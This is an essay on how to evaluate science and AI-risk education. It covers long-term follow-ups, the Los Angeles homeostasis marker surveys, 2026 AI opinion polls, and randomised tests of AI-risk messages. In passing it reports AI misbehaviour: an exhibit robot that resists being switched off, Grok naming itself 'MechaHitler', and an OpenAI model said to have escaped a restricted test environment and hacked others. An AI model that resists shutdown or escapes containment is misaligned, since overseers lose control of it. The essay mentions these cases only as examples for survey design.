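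People can remember an exhibit without remembering its point. Years later, a visitor may describe a simulated robot that wouldn't let her switch it off, but mistakenly think it was afraid of dying. The interviewer should also ask why the robot behaved that way, and mark the explanation as strictly as on the first day.

One kind of memory can also change without the other. At another science centre, researchers asked visitors about two exhibits that had interested them, and asked again a month later. Memories of the encounter stayed stable, but memories of the ideas improved for about a third of the visitors, stayed the same for a third and got worse for the rest.

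### Planning a follow-up

Researchers who study informal learning over long periods run into four main problems: attribution, attrition, data collection and analysis.

Attribution is the hardest problem, because people keep learning from other sources. Johnson and colleagues concluded that isolating the long-term effect of a single zoo visit "may be impossible", and recommended studying how visits contribute alongside school, family and the media. Evaluators can ask people what else they have read or watched since the event, which at least identifies those who have had other chances to learn. It is also more honest to say that a talk contributed to someone's understanding than that it caused it. But a funder choosing between two projects still needs to know how much each one contributed. Researchers can measure this with controlled experiments if they also follow up people who never saw the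 message.

Researchers can reduce attrition by spending effort and money on keeping people in a study. The Museum of Science and Industry in Chicago has tracked 228 graduates of its youth programme through university and beyond. Its researchers explained the study to families a year before it began, and more than 90 per cent of those eligible joined. They collected several ways to contact each person, including through their parents, paid people for taking part, and sent short, informal reminders at different times of day. In the first four rounds they lost an average of 6 per cent a year, compared with the roughly 20 per cent they had expected. The rate rose to 13 per cent in 2020, during the pandemic.

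Statistical methods can fill some of the remaining gaps. Multiple imputation, for example, uses people's earlier answers to generate many plausible versions of the missing ones, then combines the results. This works if people who didn't reply would have answered like those with similar records who did, but not if they didn't reply because they had forgotten the talk, since nothing they wrote on the day would reveal that.

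The main choice in data collection is whether to follow people forward from the event or ask them later to look back on it. Asking them to look back is quicker and cheaper, and by then they may be able to see what the experience led to. But they may misremember what they used to think, as visitors can when they fill in a "before visit" column.

Averages can hide groups that changed in different ways. When researchers in the United States followed young people from age 11 to 13, average interest fell in three of the four areas of science, technology and mathematics they asked about. Almost all of the fall came from the least interested 24 per cent, while interest among the rest held steady or grew. An evaluator can guard against this by reporting results for newcomers to a subject separately, as Kestin and Soares did for the Harvard talk.

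A small study is enough for this. Suppose the organisers of a talk for 150 people have $1,000 for a follow-up. They could email everyone for almost nothing and perhaps hear from 15. Or they could pick 50 people at random, ask for their phone numbers at the door and pay each of them $20 to answer two questions six months later. If 40 of the 50 replied, the missing answers would leave a 20-point range of possible results, instead of a 90-point range. The organisers should tell people to expect a message but not what it will ask, so that nobody looks up the answers first.

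Course providers can follow people up most easily because they already have their students' addresses. YouTube creators don't know who watched their videos. They can invite viewers to sign up for a later survey, but those who accept will mostly be people who liked the video enough to watch to the end.

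## Surveying a whole population for one taught idea

An evaluator who can't trace a project's audience can look for the project's effects in the whole local population. The evaluator picks a marker concept, one little-known idea that the project teaches, and asks a random sample of local people to explain it. If more people can explain it than before, and they had almost no other way to learn it, the project probably taught them.

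Falk and Needham (2011), in *Measuring the Impact of a Science Center on Its Community*, compare a marker to a radioactive tracer. The marker idea may matter little in itself, but it shows how far the rest of the teaching has spread. They wanted a measure that didn't depend on people reporting what they had learned or remembering where they had learned it.

### The word "homeostasis" in Los Angeles

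The California Science Center in Los Angeles opened in 1998, replacing an older museum. Admission was free, and the center recorded more than a million visits a year. One of its best-known exhibits was a ten-minute show starring Tess, a 50-foot mechanical woman, and Walt, her animated sidekick. They explained homeostasis, the process by which the body's organs work together to keep conditions such as temperature and oxygen level fairly constant. Most American high schools teach the word in biology, but few adults know it.

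During the first three months, researchers asked a random sample of visitors what homeostasis meant. Seven per cent could give an acceptable definition on the way in, and 57 per cent could on the way out. Among first-time visitors, 72 per cent went to the show, and 85 per cent of those could define the word afterwards.

To find out whether people outside the building knew the word, the researchers then telephoned 832 adults in five varied communities of Los Angeles County in 2000, and 1,008 in 2009. *Utilizing Indicator-Based Methods* (Falk and Needham, 2016) added results from a third survey in 2015.

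| Los Angeles adults | 2000 | 2009 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had visited the centre | 23% | 45% | 67% |
| Could define homeostasis | 10% | 20% | 36% |
| Share of correct answers that came from visitors | 75% | 61% | 76% |

Of those who could define the word, only 2 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2009 said they had learned it at the centre. Large majorities said they had learned it at school. Falk and Needham suggest that people credit the place where they first met an idea, even if they understood it only later. Someone who half remembered the word from a biology lesson might have needed Tess to make sense of it. If so, asking people where they learned something would understate what a museum had taught them. But many of those who credited school may in fact have learned the word there.

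Falk and Needham concluded that the surveys gave "strong evidence" that the centre had improved the public's long-term understanding of science. The centre paid for part of the research.

### Three objections

Jensen, who also worked on the zoo surveys, and Lister disputed this conclusion in *Evaluating Indicator-Based Methods of ‘Measuring Long-Term Impacts of a Science Center’* (2016). They argued that the study had no true baseline, that it did not show how reliably the researchers had scored the answers, and that the results did not support the conclusion.

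The missing baseline is the least serious problem. A 1997 telephone survey of greater Los Angeles had not provided a baseline for homeostasis, so the researchers used the figure for arriving visitors, 7 per cent of whom could define the word. Visitors had chosen to come, so they did not represent the city. Falk and Needham reply that science centre visitors tend to know more science than other people, so the city's true figure was probably lower. They are right about the direction of the error, and a baseline that is too high makes later growth look smaller.

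Falk and Needham conceded that they should have described their scoring, and then did so. Five physiologists helped write the scoring standard, which accepted answers describing "the balance or equilibrium that organisms or cells strive to maintain". Falk and two other experts practised on a third of the 1998 answers and revised the standard. They then scored another third separately and agreed 95 per cent of the time. This is good agreement, although two scorers will often agree by chance when most answers are wrong.

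The later surveys are more worrying because Falk scored those answers alone. If he became slightly more generous over the years, knowledge would seem to grow. This is worth checking because the share of adults who said they had heard of homeostasis barely changed, from 44 per cent in 2000 to 41 per cent in 2009, while the share who could define it doubled. People may have come to understand a word they already recognised, or the scoring may have loosened. A new scorer could find out by marking the old and new answers in random order, without knowing the year of each.

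The third objection is the most serious. Jensen and Lister noticed that visitors gave 75 per cent of the correct answers in 2000 but only 61 per cent in 2009. If the centre had caused the growth in correct answers, its visitors should have given most of the new ones.

Based on the published percentages, the drop was about 28 people, though Falk and Needham dismissed it as a "minor blip" of fewer than a dozen. In 2009 about 202 people, 20 per cent of 1,008, answered correctly. If 75 per cent of them had been visitors, there would have been about 151 visitors, but there were about 123. The reply's own chi-square test, with a value of 4.92, also fits these numbers.

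### Visitors and non-visitors

A better test than either side used is to calculate from the published figures what share of visitors and of non-visitors knew the word in each survey. In 2000, 10 per cent of adults could define it, and three quarters of those had visited, so visitors who knew the word made up 7.5 per cent of all adults. Since 23 per cent of adults had visited, about 33 per cent of visitors knew it (7.5 ÷ 23). The remaining 2.5 per cent were among the 77 per cent of adults who had never visited, so about 3 per cent of non-visitors knew it (2.5 ÷ 77).

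| Could define homeostasis | 2000 | 2009 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 33% | 27% | 41% |
| Non-visitors | 3% | 14% | 26% |

By 2015, people who had never visited the centre were about eight times as likely to know the word as non-visitors had been in 2000. Some could have learned it from friends or children who had seen the show. But only 41 per cent of visitors could define it, and to account for the increase, those visitors would have had to teach it to a quarter of non-visitors.

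More visiting can't explain the growth either. If visitors and non-visitors had still known the word at their 2000 rates, the rise in visiting to 67 per cent would have brought the citywide figure to about 23 per cent in 2015, but the actual figure was 36 per cent.

A rough estimate of the centre's contribution assumes that its visitors would have known the word as often as non-visitors did if they had not gone. On that assumption, the centre added 7 percentage points to the citywide figure in 2000, 6 in 2009 and 10 in 2015. It would therefore account for about 3 of the 26 points by which the citywide figure rose between 2000 and 2015.

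The assumption probably overstates the centre's effect, because visitors had more education and read more about science than non-visitors. Even so, 10 points would be several hundred thousand adults in a county of 10 million people, a remarkable result for a ten-minute show. The centre may well have taught many people what homeostasis means without causing most of the increase.

Falk and Needham took the 2015 survey as support because visitors' share of the correct answers had returned to 76 per cent. But by then visitors made up 67 per cent of all adults. Their three-quarters share in 2000 was much more impressive because they made up less than a quarter of the population.

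The reply also gives the share of adults who had visited by 2009 as 40 per cent instead of 45. With that figure, 31 per cent of visitors and 13 per cent of non-visitors knew the word that year, so the pattern stays the same.

The cause of the increase is unclear. Schools may have taught the word better, or people may have looked it up online. The people surveyed in 2009 were also more educated. Even after the researchers weighted the samples to match the census, 47 per cent had a college degree, compared with 38 per cent in 2000. That could explain part of the rise, but hardly a doubling.

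### How to improve the method

Jensen and Lister would rather test the same people before and after a visit, assign visits at random, or follow a sample of visitors and non-visitors for years. Falk and Needham answered that people drop out of long studies, that repeated questioning can change how the rest respond, and that a contrived experiment may not suit people who learn by choice. They still thought a marker was worth using, but only alongside other methods.

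Asking about a second word would have helped and taken little extra effort. Suppose the researchers had also asked about osmosis, another word from school biology, and the centre had no exhibit on it. If knowledge of osmosis had also more than tripled in 15 years, the most likely causes would be schools, the internet or looser scoring. If it had stayed level while knowledge of homeostasis rose, the case that Tess caused the rise would be much stronger.

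*International Science Centre Impact Study* (Falk, Needham and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 6,089 adults and 5,792 teenagers near 17 science centres in 13 countries. People who had used the centres were more likely to be knowledgeable about science and engaged with it. But in any country, people who already like science are also more likely to visit a science centre, so a larger study would not by itself show whether the visits made the difference.

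### Choosing a marker for AI risk

A good marker concept for an AI risk project would be one that few people know beforehand, so that a rise stands out. People should be able to learn it from almost no other source, and a scorer should be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Homeostasis met the first and third criteria but not the second, because Los Angeles schools were also teaching it.

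A survey that used "MechaHitler", the name Grok gave itself, as a marker for AI in Context's second video could count people who remember a headline but never saw the video, because the episode was in the news before the video came out. The name is otherwise a good marker. It comes from a 1992 video game but had no link with Grok before July 2025, and the question "What does MechaHitler have to do with AI?" has a clear answer.

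Instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, comes closer. Few members of the public are likely to know it, since most of the AI experts in the 2025 survey were unfamiliar with it, and a scorer could use a rubric like the one for the hospital question. But many books, videos and courses teach it, so no single project could take credit if more people came to know it. Such a rise would suggest that AI risk education as a whole was reaching people, which might interest a funder who supports the whole field.

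A project can avoid this problem by inventing its own marker, such as a story about a delivery robot that has only ever served houses with red doors. A speaker could call it "the red-door robot", tell the story in every talk and video, and later ask people what went wrong with the robot. If nobody else has used the story, the baseline is close to zero. People who hear the story from a friend also count, rightly, as part of the project's effect.

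The survey has to ask people to explain the idea, not only whether they have heard of it. In Los Angeles in 2000, more than four times as many people said they had heard of homeostasis as could define it. Some people will claim to know anything, so the survey should also include a decoy that nobody has taught, such as "the blue-ladder robot". If 6 per cent say they have heard of the taught idea, "the red-door robot", and 4 per cent say they have heard of the decoy, perhaps 2 per cent have really heard of the taught idea.

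Careless answers matter more here than in an ordinary poll because the true figure is so small. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) describes an online poll, open to anyone who signed up, in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and got 3 per cent. An error of that size would hide a marker that only 2 per cent of people knew.

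### How many people a project must reach

Most AI risk projects are too small for a population survey to detect. In the invented example of the $50,000 video, 10,000 people learned the idea because of it. If they were all American adults, a pollster would have to question about 27,000 American adults to expect to find one of them. The organizers of the pop-up museum in Berlin hope for 500 visitors in a city of nearly 4 million, and a survey of 1,000 residents would probably miss all of them.

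Even a video with millions of views will have reached few of the people in a national survey. AI in Context's first video had 8.9 million views by December 2025. If every view had come from a different American adult, which is far from true, about 33 people in a sample of 1,000 would have watched it. If a quarter of them could explain its main idea, that would be about eight people.

Chance also limits what a survey can detect. If 1 per cent of 1,000 people know a marker before a campaign and 2 per cent of another 1,000 know it afterwards, the difference is ten people and could easily be due to chance. A rise to 3 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance.

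The method therefore suits a campaign concentrated in one place. Suppose organisers spend a year telling the story of the red-door robot in a town of 80,000 adults, through talks, a library display and a newspaper column. At the end, 6 per cent of a random sample can explain it, compared with none in a similar town 100 miles away. That would mean about 4,800 people in the first town knew the story. The organisers could fairly take credit for this, but they wouldn't know whether those people had understood anything else.

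### What the 2026 polls found

Pollsters already survey whole populations about AI, and their results are free. The latest AP-NORC poll, by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said "too quickly", compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

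Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found in September that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that in a poll for *Politico* that month, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, including 17 per cent who thought it "almost certain".

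These questions measure belief, but they don't show what worried respondents have in mind. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Many of the 73 per cent may therefore be thinking of terrorists or hostile governments. If a campaign teaches why people might lose control of AI, a worried answer isn't enough to show that the respondent understood its argument.

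Research!America, an American group that promotes medical research, treats a change in belief as if it were learning. The title of its chart links Americans' growing concern about the risks of AI to their learning more about it, but the chart measures only their concern. The share who agreed that AI presents significant risks, such as job loss or loss of privacy, rose from about 33 per cent in 2020 to 49 per cent in 2026.

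### Comparing one poll with another

Small differences in question wording can make public opinion appear to change when it hasn't. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 per cent in February. The polling company YouGov (2026) put it at 71 per cent in May, and AP-NORC found 64 per cent in September. Someone comparing these figures might conclude that alarm rose in the spring and faded by the autumn.

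In the February poll, 16 per cent of people were "not sure", while nearly everyone in the September AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Among people who chose a speed, 75 per cent said "too quickly" in February and 65 per cent in September. The two polls therefore show either no change or a fall of ten points, depending on whether an analyst counts the undecided.

Polls that repeat the same question give better evidence. Roser reports that when Pew first asked in 2021, about two people were more concerned than excited about AI for every one who was more excited than concerned. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, though Pew had changed the introduction to the question.

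Most of the other repeated questions also show growing worry. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives figures for Australia, and Gallup (2026) covers Americans' expectations about jobs.

| Share who agreed | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% |
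| Conservatives concerned about the same (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% |
| Australians who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits (Lowy Institute) | 52% (2024) | 64% |
| Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (Gallup) | 73% (2025) | 79% |
| Americans who expect more harm than good from AI in their daily lives (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) |

The first two rows are hard to explain by learning alone. Liberals and conservatives started at about the same level but were 17 points apart three years later. Conservatives may have seen different videos, but they may also have been influenced by President Trump, who has dismissed warnings about existential risk.

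### Why a campaign can't claim the trend

If an organisation released a video about AI risk at the start of September 2026 and found that public concern was higher at the end of the month, other events in between could also have raised concern. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed his call. The interviews for the *Politico* poll began within days. Quinnipiac University Poll opened its report with recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its British results to a week of such warnings.

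The organisation can calculate the largest effect its video could have had. Suppose it reached 3 per cent of adults, and 60 per cent of those viewers were already worried about AI. Even if it alarmed all the others, it would have raised the national figure by only 3 per cent of 40 per cent, or 1.2 points. The AP-NORC poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points, so it could not reliably detect even this maximum effect. If concern had risen by eight points, at least 6.8 of those points must have had other causes, unless viewers persuaded other people.

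A flat trend also doesn't prove that a campaign failed. Conservatives were about as concerned about AI ending humanity in 2026 as in 2023. The poll would show the same result whether a campaign aimed at them had achieved nothing or had worried thousands of people while the president was reassuring thousands of others.

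## Experiments that assign who sees the message

A poll mixes a campaign's effect with the effects of everything else that happened during the campaign. An evaluator can separate them by randomly choosing who sees the campaign's message. Suppose a computer takes 2,000 people and picks 1,000 at random to receive a video about AI risk, while the rest receive one about volcanoes. The two groups will contain similar numbers of programmers, anxious parents and people who distrust experts. They will also be similar in ways that nobody thought to ask about, and both will be exposed to the same news.

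If 40 per cent of the people shown the video can later explain why an AI system might resist being switched off, and 25 per cent of those not shown it can, the video's effect is about 15 percentage points. The second group indicates how many in the first could have explained this without the video, which researchers using other designs have to guess. Some of the difference may be due to chance, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

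The volcano video also helps rule out effects of simply taking part. *DeliberationBench* (2026) similarly had a random quarter of participants chat with a chatbot about travel, while most discussed a policy with it. Half of the policy topics concerned chatbots, so just using one could have changed people's views.

### Paid participants and real viewers

Most researchers who have tested AI risk messages recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Paid participants usually read or watch to the end, while many ordinary viewers leave early. In the invented $50,000 video, only a quarter of viewers reached the explanation at minute 12. If the video raised understanding by 20 points among paid participants who saw all of it, the average rise among ordinary viewers might be closer to 5 points. This estimate is rough because the viewers who stay are probably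 more interested than the paid participants and may already know more.

Random assignment makes the two groups in an experiment similar to each other, but both may still differ from the public, so the result may not hold for the country as a whole. In a discussion of one of these tests, Peter Wildeford warned that Prolific's participants were unusually liberal and educated.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's tests

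The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch advocacy group, was one of the first organisations to measure the effect of AI risk messages. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the Observatory's first test, which Alexia Georgiadis ran on 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Each group read one article or watched one video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings, and answered the same questions before and after.

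For the main question, people had to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, starting with the most likely. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, "robots" and "computers" counted as mentions of AI, but "technology" did not. The question doesn't mention AI, so people can't give the expected answer just by agreeing with a statement.

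On average, 40 per cent of participants either named AI for the first time after the message or moved it higher on their list. The figure ranged from 26 to 64 per cent, depending on which article or video they saw. People's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

In the Observatory's second test, in April 2023, 350 Americans each saw one of seven articles or videos. The share who named AI for the first time or ranked it higher was about 30 per cent for two items from Fox News and 52 per cent for one from *The Economist*. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* covers the same test's policy questions on whether AI laboratories should pause training more capable systems and whether the government should require them to.

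Neither test had a control group, because everyone saw a message about AI. The Observatory's scoring made this worse by counting any rise in a person's estimate as increased awareness and any fall as no effect. As Vasco Grilo pointed out in the comments on Otto's summary, people who answered carelessly both times could therefore only raise the result. Measuring the rise in the average estimate avoids that problem, but it doesn't remove the pressure to give a higher number after watching a warning.

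Asking people to name a threat works much better before a message than straight after it, because someone who has just watched a video about asteroids will probably name asteroids. Asking again a month later would help, but a control group wouldn't solve the problem, because its members wouldn't have been reminded of asteroids.

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets were more persuasive, which is plausible, but the items also differed in length, speaker and argument. With 50 people per item, the gap between *The Economist* at 52 per cent and CNN at 48 per cent was only two people.

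### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports much stronger experiments. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three studies between February and June 2024. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions on one topic: AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines differed between groups in topic but not in style.

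The headlines about extinction made people more likely to think AI could cause such a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they had tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and with that many, a few are likely to look true by chance.

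Hoes and Gilardi were mainly interested in the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after adjustment. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction.

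That is a fair reading of the ratings, but people could rate every risk as highly as they liked. The critics worry mostly about the attention of newspapers and governments, which have limited time. An experiment on individual readers can't show how an editor chooses stories for the front page.

### Fear and hope

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna, an Oxford master's student, compared emotional tones by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. One article focused on the dangers, another described promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and moved to hope.

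The fearful article raised people's assessment of AI risk the most. In the control group, 2 per cent rated the risk 7 out of 7, compared with 9 per cent of those who read the fearful article. That article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, but the differences between them were not significant, so the experiment doesn't show which article worked best. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, and an automatic summary on the forum where Johanna posted the results presented this as a finding.

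Johanna used only one article for each tone, so the differences could come from something other than tone, such as credibility. Readers did find the fearful article less credible. She also advises caution because she ran too many tests without firm hypotheses. Her most reliable results are the comparisons with the control group.

### An argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a more casual poll in which people estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. One "argument" provided an unusually useful comparison. It said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, but was introduced, like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity.

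Estimates rose by an average of about 1.3 points for the ten real arguments. Across the whole poll, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The argument about music ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, but third from the top for how compelling people rated it.

Each argument had only about 45 readers, so the exact ranking means little. But if people call an argument about music a compelling case for human extinction, an evaluator can't learn much from asking an audience whether a talk was compelling. Those readers may have been polite or may not have read the argument closely.

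The poll also suggests that a speaker who teaches better, by explaining both the argument and the best objection to it, may appear less effective than one who explains only the argument. AI Impacts first listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. When it left the counterarguments out of later rounds, estimates rose overall.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. It cited experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5 per cent, while respondents' average estimate beforehand was 24 per cent. A commenter suggested that readers had moved towards the experts' figure. If so, they had learned a fact about expert opinion, but their lower estimates counted against the argument.

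### A packet of warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They randomly assigned 800 people to read neutral articles about AI that either did or did not use such language, and found little or no difference between the groups. Another 100 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts about catastrophic risks, so the researchers could check whether reading anything in a single session could change opinions.

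After reading the packet, people thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which are how many times more likely the data are if views changed than if they didn't. The factor was 147,324 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people's views changed about humans losing control of AI, which is the fear AI risk educators most often explain.

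These figures compare the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. For safety testing, people also answered different questions before and after reading, so the second set may have drawn more pessimistic answers whatever they had read. Readers of the neutral packets answered the same two sets, so subtracting their change from the Doomsday readers' change would have removed this problem and made full use of the random assignment.

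Hou and colleagues also gave readers a comprehension test after each article and dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. This removed 3 per cent of those who read the Doomsday article but 19 per cent of those whose article described language models without human terms. Dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, because a harder text may leave only its most careful readers. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis, then repeat it without those who failed.

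### Tests of which message people prefer

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on six themes. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was most compelling and which least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

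Measuring which messages people prefer does not show which ones change what they think or do. Someone may prefer a message about jobs because she already agrees with it, and so learn little from it. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction slightly changed what people thought. To find out which theme leads to action, researchers could show each theme to a separate random group and count how many people in each group sign a petition.

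The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt while listening to a script (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In July, the script argued for worrying about catastrophe by citing warnings from the heads of AI companies, which didn't persuade conservatives. In August, it described an OpenAI model that had escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

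Many participants had not heard of the incident and were horrified, so the story may well have persuaded them. But the August groups contained different people, heard a script that had also changed in other ways, and met after weeks of further news. Engagious could have tested the story itself by playing the old script to a random half of the August participants.

Wilson's study had a similar problem. After a three-minute article about superintelligence, 52 per cent of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how many would have given the same answer after an article about music.

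### What these tests measured

| Test | People | Comparison group | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto, first Observatory test | 500 | None | Beliefs |
| Second Observatory test | 350 | None | Beliefs, concern and policy support |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | No headlines | Mainly beliefs |
| Johanna | 1,200 | Control group | Beliefs, policy support and plans to learn more |
| AI Impacts | About 500 | Argument about music | Beliefs |
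| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | 97 | Available but not used | Beliefs |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | None | Preferred messages |

None of these tests measured whether a message helped people understand an argument. AI Impacts asked people whether they understood what they had read, but didn't test whether they had. Hou and colleagues did test understanding, but used the scores only to decide whose answers to keep. Hoes and Gilardi could have learned a good deal by asking every group the question about the hospital that plans to switch off its AI system. The question would have added about a minute to the survey.

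Researchers can also test whether people can use what they have learned. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) showed a random group a warning about persuasion by AI and showed a control group nothing. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their views, and the warning helped people resist. People can resist without understanding, however, by distrusting everything a chatbot says, including what is true. Researchers could use the same design to test understanding by showing a random group a video about AI risk and then asking everyone to find the flaw in a company's safety test.

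No one appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or to watch one of AI in Context's videos. Both experiments would be feasible. A copy of the book costs about as much as paying a participant for an hour, though many people who received one would never open it.

### Whether an effect lasts

None of the tests in the table included a follow-up. Otto cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects tend to persist, but that figure is an average from other subjects.

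A control group is as useful months later as it is on the day. Suppose an evaluator tests both groups twice and everyone replies.

| Can explain the argument | Straight after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the video | 45% | 38% |
| Control group | 25% | 30% |
| Difference | 20 points | 8 points |

The difference between the groups fell by 12 points, because the viewers lost seven points and the control group gained five, perhaps by learning from the news. An evaluator who followed up only the viewers would see the seven-point drop and think that most of the gain had lasted. The video still gave many of its viewers a head start of up to three months, which could matter if a vote took place in that time.

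The evaluator has to try equally hard to get replies from both groups. If the organisers send warm reminders to the viewers but a single email to the control group, the people who reply in the two groups will no longer be comparable.

Deliberative polls are a good model for longer studies. Organisers invite a random sample of citizens to read balanced material, question experts and discuss an issue, and also survey a control group. In one poll, held years before the current debate about AI, more than 500 American voters spent a weekend discussing five national issues. About a year later, they still voted differently from the control group. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a similar event in October 2025, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. It dealt with a Colorado law on automated decisions rather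 than catastrophic risk, but the same format would suit a question on which experts disagree.

### Inviting people at random

An evaluator can run an experiment on a real audience by choosing at random whom to invite. Suppose a speaker is coming to a library with 4,000 members to talk about AI risk. The library invites a random 2,000 of them, but anyone else who hears about the talk can also come. Two months later, it asks all 4,000 members to explain the speaker's argument. Assume that all of them reply, though this is unrealistic.

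| | Invited | Not invited |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Attended | 600 (30%) | 100 (5%) |
| Could explain the argument | 400 (20%) | 300 (15%) |

The invitation raised understanding by 5 points. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect, because it compares everyone the library meant to reach with everyone it didn't, whether or not they came. It is the right figure for deciding whether the invitations were worth sending.

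The talk's effect on those who came because of the invitation is larger. The invitation raised attendance by 25 points, so those people must account for the whole difference in understanding:

effect of attending = difference in understanding ÷ difference in attendance = 5 ÷ 25 = 0.20, or 20 points

Comparing the invited members who came with those who stayed at home would overstate the effect of attending. Suppose 260 of the 600 who came could explain the argument (43 per cent), compared with 140 of the 1,400 who stayed at home (10 per cent). Part of this 33-point gap exists because the people who came were already more interested. The calculation based on invitations avoids this mistake because it doesn't compare people who chose to come with people who chose not to.

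The calculation assumes that the invitation affects understanding only by getting people to the talk. If the leaflet explains the argument, some members will learn it at home, and the calculation will wrongly count that learning as an effect of the talk. Members who attend may also explain the argument to friends who weren't invited, which would make the talk seem less effective than it was. The 20-point estimate applies only to people who come because they were invited. The talk might have a larger or smaller effect on those who would have come anyway or wouldn't come at all.

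80,000 Hours could have run this kind of experiment when it announced its first video to 500,000 newsletter subscribers. It could have left the announcement out of a random tenth of the emails for a month, then surveyed some subscribers who received it and some who didn't.

### Staggered releases and waiting lists

When a project will reach different places at different times anyway, its organisers can draw lots for the order. Suppose an exhibition on AI risk will visit 20 towns. Ten of them, chosen at random, get it in spring and the others in autumn, and an evaluator surveys all 20 in summer. Friedman gave up on an experiment that would have required building museums in randomly chosen cities, but the organisers of a touring exhibition only need to randomise the order of the places they already plan to visit.

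The evaluator can't treat the people in one town as separate pieces of evidence, because they share schools, employers and a local newspaper. If each town supplies *m* people and *ρ* measures how alike their answers are, the evaluator should divide the total number of people by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With 100 people from each town and a *ρ* of only 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02, or 2.98. The 2,000 people surveyed then provide about as much information as 670 people chosen separately. Adding towns therefore helps more than surveying more people in each one.

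Online videos are harder to stagger by region, since anyone can send a link to a friend in another town, but their makers can still advertise in only some regions. The advertising has to get a large share of local people to watch, though, or a regional survey won't detect the effect.

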